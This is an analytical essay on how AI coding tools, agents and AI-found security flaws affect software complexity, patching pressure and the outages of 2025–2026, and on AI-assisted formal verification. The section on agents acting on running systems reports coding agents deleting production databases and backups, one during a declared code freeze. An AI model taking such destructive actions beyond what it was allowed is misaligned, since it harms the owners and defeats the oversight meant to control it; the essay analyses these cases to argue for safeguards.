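Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have studied open-source projects that adopted AI tools, using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in projects that adopted a tool and subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects that did not. The result is the tool's effect only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool.

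*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that can change many files at once. The study matched 806 projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and followed both groups until August 2025.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu studied coding agents such as Devin and OpenAI's Codex, which can complete a whole task and submit the result for review. Their data run to November 2025. An agent was the first AI tool to leave visible traces in 401 projects, which they compared with 606 others. Another 117 projects had already used an AI editor, and the comparison group for these had only 73.

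Both studies counted warnings from a program that checks code for possible faults without running it. They also measured cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Each decision or loop raises the score, and those inside others raise it more. Three yes-or-no decisions in a row add 3, while three nested inside one another add 1 + 2 + 3, or 6.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
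|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded changes per month | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues summarise the results for their two groups as rises of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity. The Cursor paper gives the rise in complexity as 25% in its discussion but 42% in its results.

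Cursor's users added far more code than usual for about two months and then returned to their earlier pace, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. He et al. estimate that higher complexity slows later work, much as Lehman predicted. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's boost, so they suspect many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

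The evidence that Cursor caused the rise in complexity is fairly good. Before adoption, the projects that adopted it and the comparison projects were changing in similar ways. The effect was also larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor settings made at least 80% of the changes. The evidence about agents is weaker, especially for projects that already had an AI editor. Those projects were already more complex than the comparison group two months before the first agent submitted anything, so the agents cannot have caused all of the difference.

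### More code or more complicated code

Larger programs usually have a higher total complexity, whoever writes them. He and colleagues therefore built a second model with stronger controls for size. In this model, adopting Cursor still raised complexity by about 9%, compared with 42% in the first model, but it no longer had a clear effect on warnings. The two models work differently, so their results can only be compared roughly, but most of the added complexity seems to have come from the amount of code.

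The 9% figure is evidence that Cursor's code was more complicated than what people would have written. The 42% figure is a better guide to how much complexity the project's developers then had to deal with. Under the second model, doubling the size of a program would raise its complexity by roughly 80%. So an AI that wrote code exactly as simple as a person's would still add a lot of complexity if it made programs much larger.

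In the agent study, complexity rose by 43% in the projects that already had an AI editor, although they added no more lines than before. This suggests that the code itself became more complicated, but the figure deserves less weight than the 9% because these are the projects with the small comparison group and the early rise.

Neither study measured interactions among parts, which matter most for cascades. A new call to an outside service doesn't raise a program's cognitive complexity score, so a program could depend on ten more services and still have the same score.

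*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) suggests that such scores also miss other things that make code hard to change. It examines pairs of changes in which the second builds on the first, and finds that code written by agents makes later work harder. Structural complexity and wordiness mostly didn't explain the difference, which often came from subtler features of how the code behaves. If that is right, a team's program could get harder to change even while its complexity scores stay low.

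### What AI-written changes contain

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked at individual code changes instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 changes that carried the signature of one of five AI tools, from 6,299 popular open-source projects, and ran checking programs on the code before and after each change. Their search covered activity from January 2024 to March 2026.

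About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem, and those changes introduced 484,366 problems in total, or about 17 each. Nearly nine in ten were "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as unused variables. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 23% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for problems over nine months old as for those under three months old, which suggests that developers tend to fix a problem early or not at all.

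The AI tools also removed problems, fixing slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748). But they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed, and added more outright errors than they removed. Most of these errors were references to something the surrounding code had never defined. The tools seem to have been better at cleaning up a piece of code than at fitting it to the code around it.

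Some of the problems could help a failure spread. The most common one, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error in the same way. In one example, Claude wrote code that ignored any error in loading a file, so the program would have carried on as if nothing had happened. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem in 2003, when their alarms stopped working without any indication. In another case, Devin wrote a request to a web service without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the service stalls. This is a form of tight coupling. The code was still in the project more than a year later.

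Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were not real. A larger weakness is that they could not compare AI-written changes with changes written by people, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Their figures therefore show that AI introduces problems, but not whether it introduces more than people do.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 submissions by five AI agents with 4,027 by people in the same projects, tracking each change for 90 days after it was merged. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. The choice of agent may therefore matter as much as the decision to use one.

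Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a stricter test in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, which, despite its title, is a protocol with no results yet. They will take problems that people fixed before 2021, give agents the code as it was before each fix, and compare the agents' solutions with the human ones. They also plan to check whether the differences build up from one release to the next. One difficulty is that the human fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

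### Who deals with the extra code

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) used the limited release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021 to study how AI changed the division of work. Copilot then suggested code as a programmer typed, and it officially supported only five programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, from July 2020 to July 2022.

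The projects with Copilot support received more code, but contributors had to revise their submissions 2.4% more before acceptance. The least active contributors made 43.5% more changes. The most active quarter made 19% fewer changes and reviewed 6.5% more submissions from others.

The rise in revisions is small, and either worse code or stricter reviewers could have caused it. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot. If something else affected Python projects in those two years, they would have attributed its effect to Copilot.

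The shift in work matters more for premise 4. The most active contributors are usually the people who know a program best. If AI lets many more people submit changes, these few experts have to check them, and the changes they don't have time to read add to the project's cognitive debt.

### Whether the findings still hold in late 2026

People's code also gets worse with time, but the Cursor study largely accounts for this by subtracting the rise in complexity in comparison projects, which were ageing too. Ageing is a stronger objection to the counts of problems in AI-written changes, which have no such comparison.

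The main studies all cover open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. A company can require reviews and tests that a volunteer project has no time for. Spotify responded to its growing number of changes by adjusting its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases, among other things. But He and colleagues note that companies may keep their staff using a tool that volunteers would have abandoned. The extra output could then last, and the complexity that comes with it could keep growing.

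How a team uses AI also seems to matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) finds that projects that keep written instructions for the AI with their code tend to lose less quality after adopting agents, though teams that write such instructions may simply be more careful in general. In DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the software engineer Viktor Farcic explains one way existing habits could carry over. An agent adding a feature imitates the existing code, so a project with unreliable tests gets more unreliable tests.

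The age of the tools is a more serious problem. The Copilot study covers a 2021 preview, and most projects in the Carnegie Mellon studies adopted their tools between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 9% could be lower, or newer models could write simpler code than people do. But better models also write much more code, and the size of a program accounted for most of the added complexity.

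More recently, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether the people who maintain software projects would accept changes written by AI agents. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and all of the changes had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, but maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

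Cognition, the AI company that makes Devin, has built a benchmark around the same question. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an agent gets a real project with one problem to fix. The grading covers whether the fix works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

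Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best score in November was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to a comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This score is not necessarily the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. In the original FrontierCode, a change scores zero if it fails any essential requirement and otherwise earns a share of the available points. Under those rules, a model could score 49% by failing half the tasks and averaging 98% on the rest, or by failing 30% and averaging 70% on the rest.

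The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the leading model of November 2026 would probably do better on routine work. But on difficult changes, it fell well short of what maintainers want. A team that merges such changes because they pass the tests is likely to take on problems that a maintainer would have caught.

### Whether releases fail more often

More complicated code would matter less if it worked just as reliably. The best-known evidence on reliability comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July of that year.

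DORA measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are themselves unplanned repairs after an incident. Heavier use of AI was associated with more instability in both 2024 and 2025, but with slower delivery in 2024 and faster delivery in 2025. DORA's explanation is that teams have adapted to working faster, while the systems around them cannot yet handle so many changes safely.

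These results are self-reported, and a survey cannot rule out that teams with unstable software turn to AI more often. People who used AI more also reported better code quality and better results for their organisations, according to a list of DORA's findings quoted by RedMonk (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the rise in warnings and complexity in the Cursor study. Developers may judge quality by what they notice while writing, and many problems appear only when somebody changes the code later.

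Instability is the share of releases that fail, so the number of failures can rise much faster than instability does. Suppose a team makes 100 releases a month and five fail. If AI doubles the team's releases and the share that fail rises only from 5% to 6%, the team has twelve failures a month instead of five. It may also have less time to investigate each one.

How tightly a company's software is coupled seems to affect what the company gains from AI. In the foreword to DORA's report, the writer Gene Kim describes a trial at Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers. Teams whose software was loosely coupled to the rest, and who got quick feedback on changes, became 20% to 30% more productive. Teams whose software was tightly coupled to the company's central business system waited longer to find out whether a change worked, and gained little or nothing.

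## What part AI played in the outages of 2025 and 2026

DORA's surveys and the studies of open-source projects describe averages, and none of them traces a particular outage to AI. AI could contribute to an outage in three ways:

- AI writes code that later fails.
- AI finds security flaws, and people break something while hurrying to repair them.
- An AI agent with access to a running system changes or deletes something.

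For the outages of November 2026, the public evidence points mainly to hurried repairs, and only in some cases.

### Code written by AI

Nobody has publicly traced a large outage to code written by AI. Woodruff (2026) concedes this in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, but argues that such outages are coming.

Microsoft denied any link to AI on 13 November, as its email service was recovering. It called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The company was still investigating and blamed a network capacity upgrade, but in its later reports it blamed the software fix from July. The denial is also ambiguous. Woodruff takes it to rule out AI-written code, but Veiga (2026), in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*,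 reports it as a denial that actions by AI agents had caused the disruption. On that narrower reading, a programmer could still have used AI to write the July fix.

Amazon's case involves a similar distinction, between changes made with AI's help and code written by AI. The Financial Times linked outages at Amazon's retail business in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes. According to Woodruff, Amazon replied that none of the outages resulted from AI-written code. Both statements could be true. If an engineer asks an AI which setting to change, gets a wrong answer and types it in, the change is AI-assisted but the AI has written no code. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to prefer the narrower wording, and outsiders cannot determine what part AI played without seeing the records of the changes.

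The lack of an outage traced to AI-written code is only modest evidence that such code is safe. Hanna and Muldowney argue in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that private companies would be reluctant to disclose such a failure because they want to defend their spending on AI. Defects can also take a long time to cause trouble. Knight Capital's defect did no harm for seven years, and much of the AI-written code now in use is only months old.

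Hanna and Muldowney doubt that AI-written code explains the November outages. They put more weight on technical debt and on companies losing knowledge of older systems when they cut staff. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026), an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania makes a similar argument and admits approving code without reviewing it thoroughly. Both are opinion pieces, not investigations, though the loss of knowledge they describe closely resembles Storey's cognitive debt.

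### What the vendors' figures are worth

The most striking figures on AI and outages come from companies that sell tools for checking or repairing software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies in July and August 2026, and 81% reported at least one incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also reported that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before engineers fully understood it.

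Undo makes money if companies worry about such incidents, and its figures rest on what managers remember or estimate. An "incident" can also be anything from a brief fault to a day without service. The larger problem is that a figure for "at least one" incident will be high even if AI's code is no worse than code written by people. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code and the company has three incidents in six months, each equally likely to start in either half. The chance that at least one starts in the AI-written half is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

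Woodruff cites two other vendors, which counted problems rather than asking for opinions. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, studied about 22,000 developers and found that incidents per submitted change rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sampled 470 submissions and found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated ones and 6.45 in human ones. But Woodruff also says that AI submissions are often several times larger. If those in CodeRabbit's sample were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, they would have had no more issues per line.

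### How AI-found flaws produced a flood of patches

A security flaw is a latent defect that an attacker can exploit. AI models found thousands of them in the months before November 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. Each serious flaw starts a race:

1. Researchers find the flaw and tell the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, and release it.
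3. Attackers learn about the flaw from the patch, or from a leak, and search for machines that don't have the patch yet.
4. Meanwhile, everyone who uses the software has to install the patch, preferably after testing it with their other systems.

The best-known race of 2026 was over PHP2Shell, the name for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about three-quarters of the web. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, explains that researchers had suspected a flaw in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it. Researchers using OpenAI's models then found a method that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Details reportedly leaked before the patches were ready.

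*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and began trying on a mass scale soon afterwards. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes websites going offline while their administrators dealt with the flaws. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Banks in Japan had gone offline by then.

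In those first days, the confirmed disruption came from the response to the flaws rather than from break-ins. The response may still have been right, because quick patching could be one reason the attacks failed, although German officials also found the flaws harder to exploit than they had expected.

PHP2Shell was only a small part of the work. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Customers install these fixes in bundles, so the number of installations did not rise eightfold. But a bundle with more fixes changes more code, so there are more possible causes to check if something stops working.

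Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to a CNBC report cited in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

### The outages at the NSA and the banks

On 16 November 2026, a failure at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed payments and kept customers out of their accounts. The next day, the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, lost the internal network its staff use for classified information.

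A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that botched patching was linked to both the NSA outage and the bank outages. Stanciuc relays a similar report from The Washington Sun, in which three people familiar with private talks said Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on hurried fixes to flaws found by AI, saying the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said the organisations were installing more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

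| Outage in November 2026 | Public explanation | Evidence of a link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Defect in a July software fix | None specific; Microsoft denied a link |
| US ground stop, 13 November | Installation of a network device | None specific |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in an in-house system | Warner's office and unnamed sources blamed patching |
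| Apple services, 17 November | Internal update | None specific |
| NSA, 17 November | Routine maintenance | A named official, Warner's office and unnamed sources blamed patching |

The evidence is best for the NSA outage. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to the patching of PHP. Clayton probably meant the PHP2Shell patches, which were then four weeks old. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", according to Tucker and Toropin (2026) in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. That is consistent with Clayton's account, because installing patches is maintenance.

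The link to AI is weaker for the bank outages. In *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026), JPMorgan's spokesman attributes the trouble to a software bug in a system on the bank's premises. A patch could have introduced or exposed the bug, but the bank did not mention one. Executives who privately blame flaws found by AI also draw attention away from their own testing.

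Reports differ on how many banks had outages. Forlini lists outages that week at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan. But Bussewitz and Sweet report that on Monday, Bank of America's and Citigroup's services were working, and their customers had trouble only in dealings with Chase. If so, Monday's failure inconvenienced customers of several banks but did not disable the other banks' systems, so it was not much of a cascade.

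Members of the government explained the week's outages differently. Deutscher reports that Clayton attributed them to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the outages had different causes. Rubio's account fits the two largest outages better, because Microsoft's defect dated from July and the ground stop began with a new router. The run of failures also drew attention to small ones that might hardly have made the news at another time. United Airlines' outage that week took some of its pilots' applications offline for half an hour and affected fewer than 150 flights.

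If Clayton and Warner's office are right about the NSA outage, AI contributed to it by increasing the pace of change, not by making the software more complex, since the flaws were already there. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Fortune that an AI can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else will break when someone fixes it, and that the person approving the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. In terms of premise 4, AI had improved people's understanding of where the flaws were much faster than their understanding of what depended on the flawed code.

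### Agents acting on running systems

AI agents have directly caused smaller failures. Woodruff describes two. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's production database, the live one its business depended on. The company had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the software. In April 2026 another agent deleted a startup's production database and all of its volume backups with a single command that took nine seconds.

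AI's role is much clearer here than in the November outages, but each failure affected one company and neither was a cascade. A careless employee with the same access could have done the same damage. The owners lacked a barrier that did not depend on the agent's judgement. A code freeze that exists only as an instruction works only if the agent obeys it, whereas an agent without permission to alter the database could not delete it even if it ignored the instruction.

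The backups in the April case protected against a broken disk but not against this command, which could delete both the database and its copies. The deletion also took only nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in. If deletions took effect only after a day, the owners would have had time to notice and cancel.

There is no public evidence that an AI agent caused any of the large outages. To cause an outage on that scale, an agent would need access to equipment that many organisations share.

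### Ten times as many changes

AI could make outages more common by increasing the number of changes, even if its changes were safer than people's. Woodruff cites a tracker of major outages at Cloudflare and at Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, and the vast majority of them began with a change. The tracker lists 63 outages since 2020, 19 of them in 2026. The 44 from 2020 to 2025 average just over seven a year, although the tracker may have missed more of the older ones.

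If a company makes *N* changes a month and a share *f* of them cause a failure, it should expect *Nf* failures a month. Suppose it makes 100 changes a month and 3% cause a failure, so it expects three failures. If it uses AI to make 1,000 changes a month and only 1% cause a failure, it should expect ten, even though each change is a third as likely to cause one. To stay at three failures, it would have to cut the rate to 0.3%.

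The harm failures do depends on how long they last as well as how many there are. If a company goes from three failures a month to ten, but now takes fifteen minutes to undo a bad change instead of an hour, its monthly downtime falls from 180 minutes to 150. Small changes are usually easier to undo than large ones, so a company that uses AI to make many small changes may have less downtime even if it has more failures.

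As failures become more frequent, overlapping failures increase much faster than single ones. Suppose failures occur at random and each takes engineers six hours to repair. At three failures a month, a new one begins during the repair of an earlier one about once every thirteen months. At ten a month, this happens about five times every six months, or about eleven times as often. Perrow's normal accidents require several failures to interact, so they have more chances to occur at a company with more failures at once, even if each failure is minor.

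A security patch, unlike a new feature, is risky to delay as well as to install. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, a week of testing would reduce this to 0.5%, and a break-in would cost ten times as much as an outage. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.15%. A bank that expects attackers to have AI too may reasonably install the patch at once and accept more outages.

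### Whether the flood of patches will pass

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Fortune that staff don't always have time to test every update, but expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then decline as companies repair their software. Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a bridge to fix a crack, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, sees a more lasting mismatch between AI, which finds flaws at machine speed, and testing and installation, which still go at human speed.

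A simple model shows what each view depends on. Suppose a company's software has 10,000 undiscovered flaws. Programmers add 100 new ones each month and people find 1% of the total, also 100, so the total stays level. Then AI raises the share found to 10% a month. The company has 1,000 flaws to patch in the first month, about 350 a month a year later, and eventually 100 a month again, with only 1,000 undiscovered flaws left. Steinhauer's peak passes, and the software ends up much safer. But if AI also triples the amount of new code, and new flaws rise in proportion, the company will eventually have 300 flaws to patch every month.

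In the model, AI improves in a single step. In practice, each stronger AI system may find flaws that earlier ones missed and start another peak. For example, people had suspected the PHP2Shell flaw for two years before AI helped them find a way to exploit it.

Steinhauer is probably right that old flaws in well-maintained software will become scarcer, but companies with fewer patches to install might still have to rush each one. The time they have to test a patch depends on how quickly attackers can exploit the flaw, and with PHP2Shell, attackers started before there was a patch to test.

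## Whether AI can understand, verify and repair systems

The models that find flaws can also explain code that nobody remembers writing, repair it, and prove that the repair works. If they do this well enough, AI adds understanding faster than it adds complexity, and premise 4 is false. For example, a team that can read only 8,000 of its 18,000 new lines a week could have a model read all of them and flag the few hundred that need a person's attention.

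### Explaining and translating old code

AI can help a lot with code whose original programmers have left. In 2025 Morgan Stanley told The Wall Street Journal about a tool that turns old code into plain-English descriptions, which programmers use to write a modern version. In about five months it had processed nine million lines and, by the bank's estimate, saved 280,000 hours of work, or about an hour for every 32 lines. The estimate doesn't measure how many descriptions were wrong. An accurate description of what code does can also leave out the reason for it. Naur thought only the programmers knew that reason, and if nobody recorded it, a model has to guess.

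Translation is easier to score, because the new program should behave like the old one. In CRUST-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, models rewrite 100 programs from C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make, into Rust, which prevents most of them. The best model tested at the time got 15 right on the first attempt. Models have improved so much since then that the 85% failure rate is out of date. But even a translation that passes every test may behave differently from the original in a case nobody tested.

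### Finding faults and repairing them

Most automated tools detect a fault by an obvious symptom, such as a crash. A logic bug often has none, because the program keeps running but breaks an unwritten rule, as when an online shop accepts an order for minus three books. Amazon's 2025 outage began with a fault of this type, when programs that each ran normally combined to empty a directory that should never have been empty. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding such bugs with AI and reports that the simplest worked best.

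Bugs are harder to repair correctly than to find. In 2025 an agent based on Claude found a real bug in numpy, a widely used library for numerical work, but proposed the wrong fix. Anthropic's researchers traced the error to a calculation in which small inaccuracies grow, and fixed that instead. Repairs also take longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that a month into one project, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws but programmers had patched only 97.

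Engineers diagnose an outage by working back from symptoms to a cause, usually in a hurry. OpenRCA, another benchmark from 2025, contains 335 failures from three large software systems, along with the systems' logs. The best model in the original tests correctly diagnosed about 11% of them. Today's models should do much better, but they still need the logs. After the US ground stop, the transportation secretary and L3Harris disagreed about whether the company had handed over its logs.

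### How formal verification works

The strongest evidence that AI can add understanding faster than it adds complexity comes from formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program has a certain property. Suppose a bank's program moves money between accounts by reading both balances, then writing the payer's new balance, then the receiver's.

1. An engineer states the property precisely: for any accounts, balances and amount, the bank's total stays the same.
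2. An engineer or an AI writes a proof. If the balances are *a* and *b* and the amount is *x*, the two accounts end up with (*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*), which equals *a* + *b*.
3. A proof checker tests each step against the rules of logic. It rejects this proof, because the sum is right only if the two accounts are different, and nothing in the program guarantees that.
4. The engineer looks at the missing case. If a customer with $100 pays $10 into the same account, the program writes $90 and then $110, because it had already read $100 as the receiver's balance. The customer has gained $10.
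5. The engineer makes the program refuse such payments, and the checker accepts the proof.

A tester could try a million pairs of different accounts without finding this fault, but the proof covers every case. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of AI. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model.

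The obstacle to formal verification used to be the labour it required. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying the 43 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 100,000 person-years.

AI has quickly reduced this labour. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the software company Galois found that Claude could complete many proof steps but needed a human "project manager". By 2026 a team of Claude agents could turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic reports that this took a little under two weeks.

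### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from a Google project that tests them by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Just ten bytes can form about 10²⁴ different inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years.

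Claude converted existing fuzz tests into statements to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each one, given any input under 64 megabytes, exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines and reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

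Comparing this with seL4's 20 person-years overstates the gain, because the seL4 team proved more about each line of code. They proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while a library proved never to crash can still give wrong answers. The 239 programs also do only one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover race conditions like the one that froze FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V processors, which few servers use.

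Some of these gaps are narrowing. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published standard. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete program on x86, a much more common type of processor. Both projects examined compiled programs rather than source code, so a compiler defect cannot undermine the proofs.

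### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take more than forty years of full-time work.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct, for four reasons:

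- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's public mathematics library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the proof without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that people found a spate of these bugs in 2026, as AI became very good at finding them. Breitner then created a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

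On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original. It passed all the checks described in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At the same speed, one person could read it in about ten weeks. The group also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version was evidently not the easiest to follow.

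This is an impressive example of AI removing complexity, but proofs are unusually easy to shorten safely. A few lines state what the proof has to establish, and a checker can confirm that the shorter version still proves it. Nobody has written down everything that people rely on a payroll program to do, so nobody can check a shorter version this way.

Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes one of them, Kevin Buzzard, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had guided the overall approach but still expected that understanding the full argument would take work. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used AI tools from three companies to write a 265-page draft guide. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it does not prove.

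### Tao on proof and understanding

The mathematician Terence Tao had anticipated this situation in a July 2026 lecture. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026), the essay based on it, argues that mathematicians want both a correct solution to a problem and a clear explanation that other mathematicians can absorb and eventually work into textbooks. People who solved a hard problem used to produce much of this understanding along the way, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. AI can produce the solution without the understanding, so the measure no longer works.

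Tao expects proofs to arrive faster than people can check, explain or absorb them. He thinks mathematicians should treat a proof as unfinished if nobody can explain it properly, even if a computer has verified it. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least "digested" of three new results, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

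The essay also warns that AI-written explanations can be too smooth. In a human-written proof, an unusually careful passage often marks where the author struggled, and readers know to slow down there. An AI may present the routine and difficult steps as equally easy, which makes the text pleasant to read but hard to learn from. The same could happen with AI-written software documentation, where the awkward parts are often the ones a maintainer most needs to know about.

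Tao's rule does not apply directly to engineering. Understanding is a large part of the purpose of mathematics, but people who use a compression library mainly want it to work, and a proof can assure them of that even if nobody understands it. The idea of a backlog applies better, because engineers keep changing their programs. The old proof may not cover the new version, so someone has to decide what that version should do and an AI has to prove that it does it.

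### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated property. The bank's program keeps the total constant, but it might still let customers spend money they don't have. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* makes the same point about the Riemann proof. No machine can check that the twenty-odd lines stating the theorem say what mathematicians mean, so people have to read them. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis meant long before anyone proved it, but few programs have such a clear statement of what they should do.

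AI can help write these statements, though not perfectly. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of problems, while the benchmark's scoring accepted 81.3%. Even at 98.8%, if errors were independent, Claude would have only about a 30% chance of getting every specification right for a system that needed 100.

The written version of a proof can also fail to match the version a computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. According to that paper, the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the computer check did not apply to the argument people were reading.

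The failures described earlier differ in how much formal verification could have helped.

| Failure | Whether a proof could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Probably, because reading a 21st item from a list of 20 is the kind of memory error that Claude's proofs rule out |
| Amazon, 2025 | Probably, if someone had required that the directory never be empty and the proof covered programs running at the same time |
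| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Only if the property included speed under heavy load |
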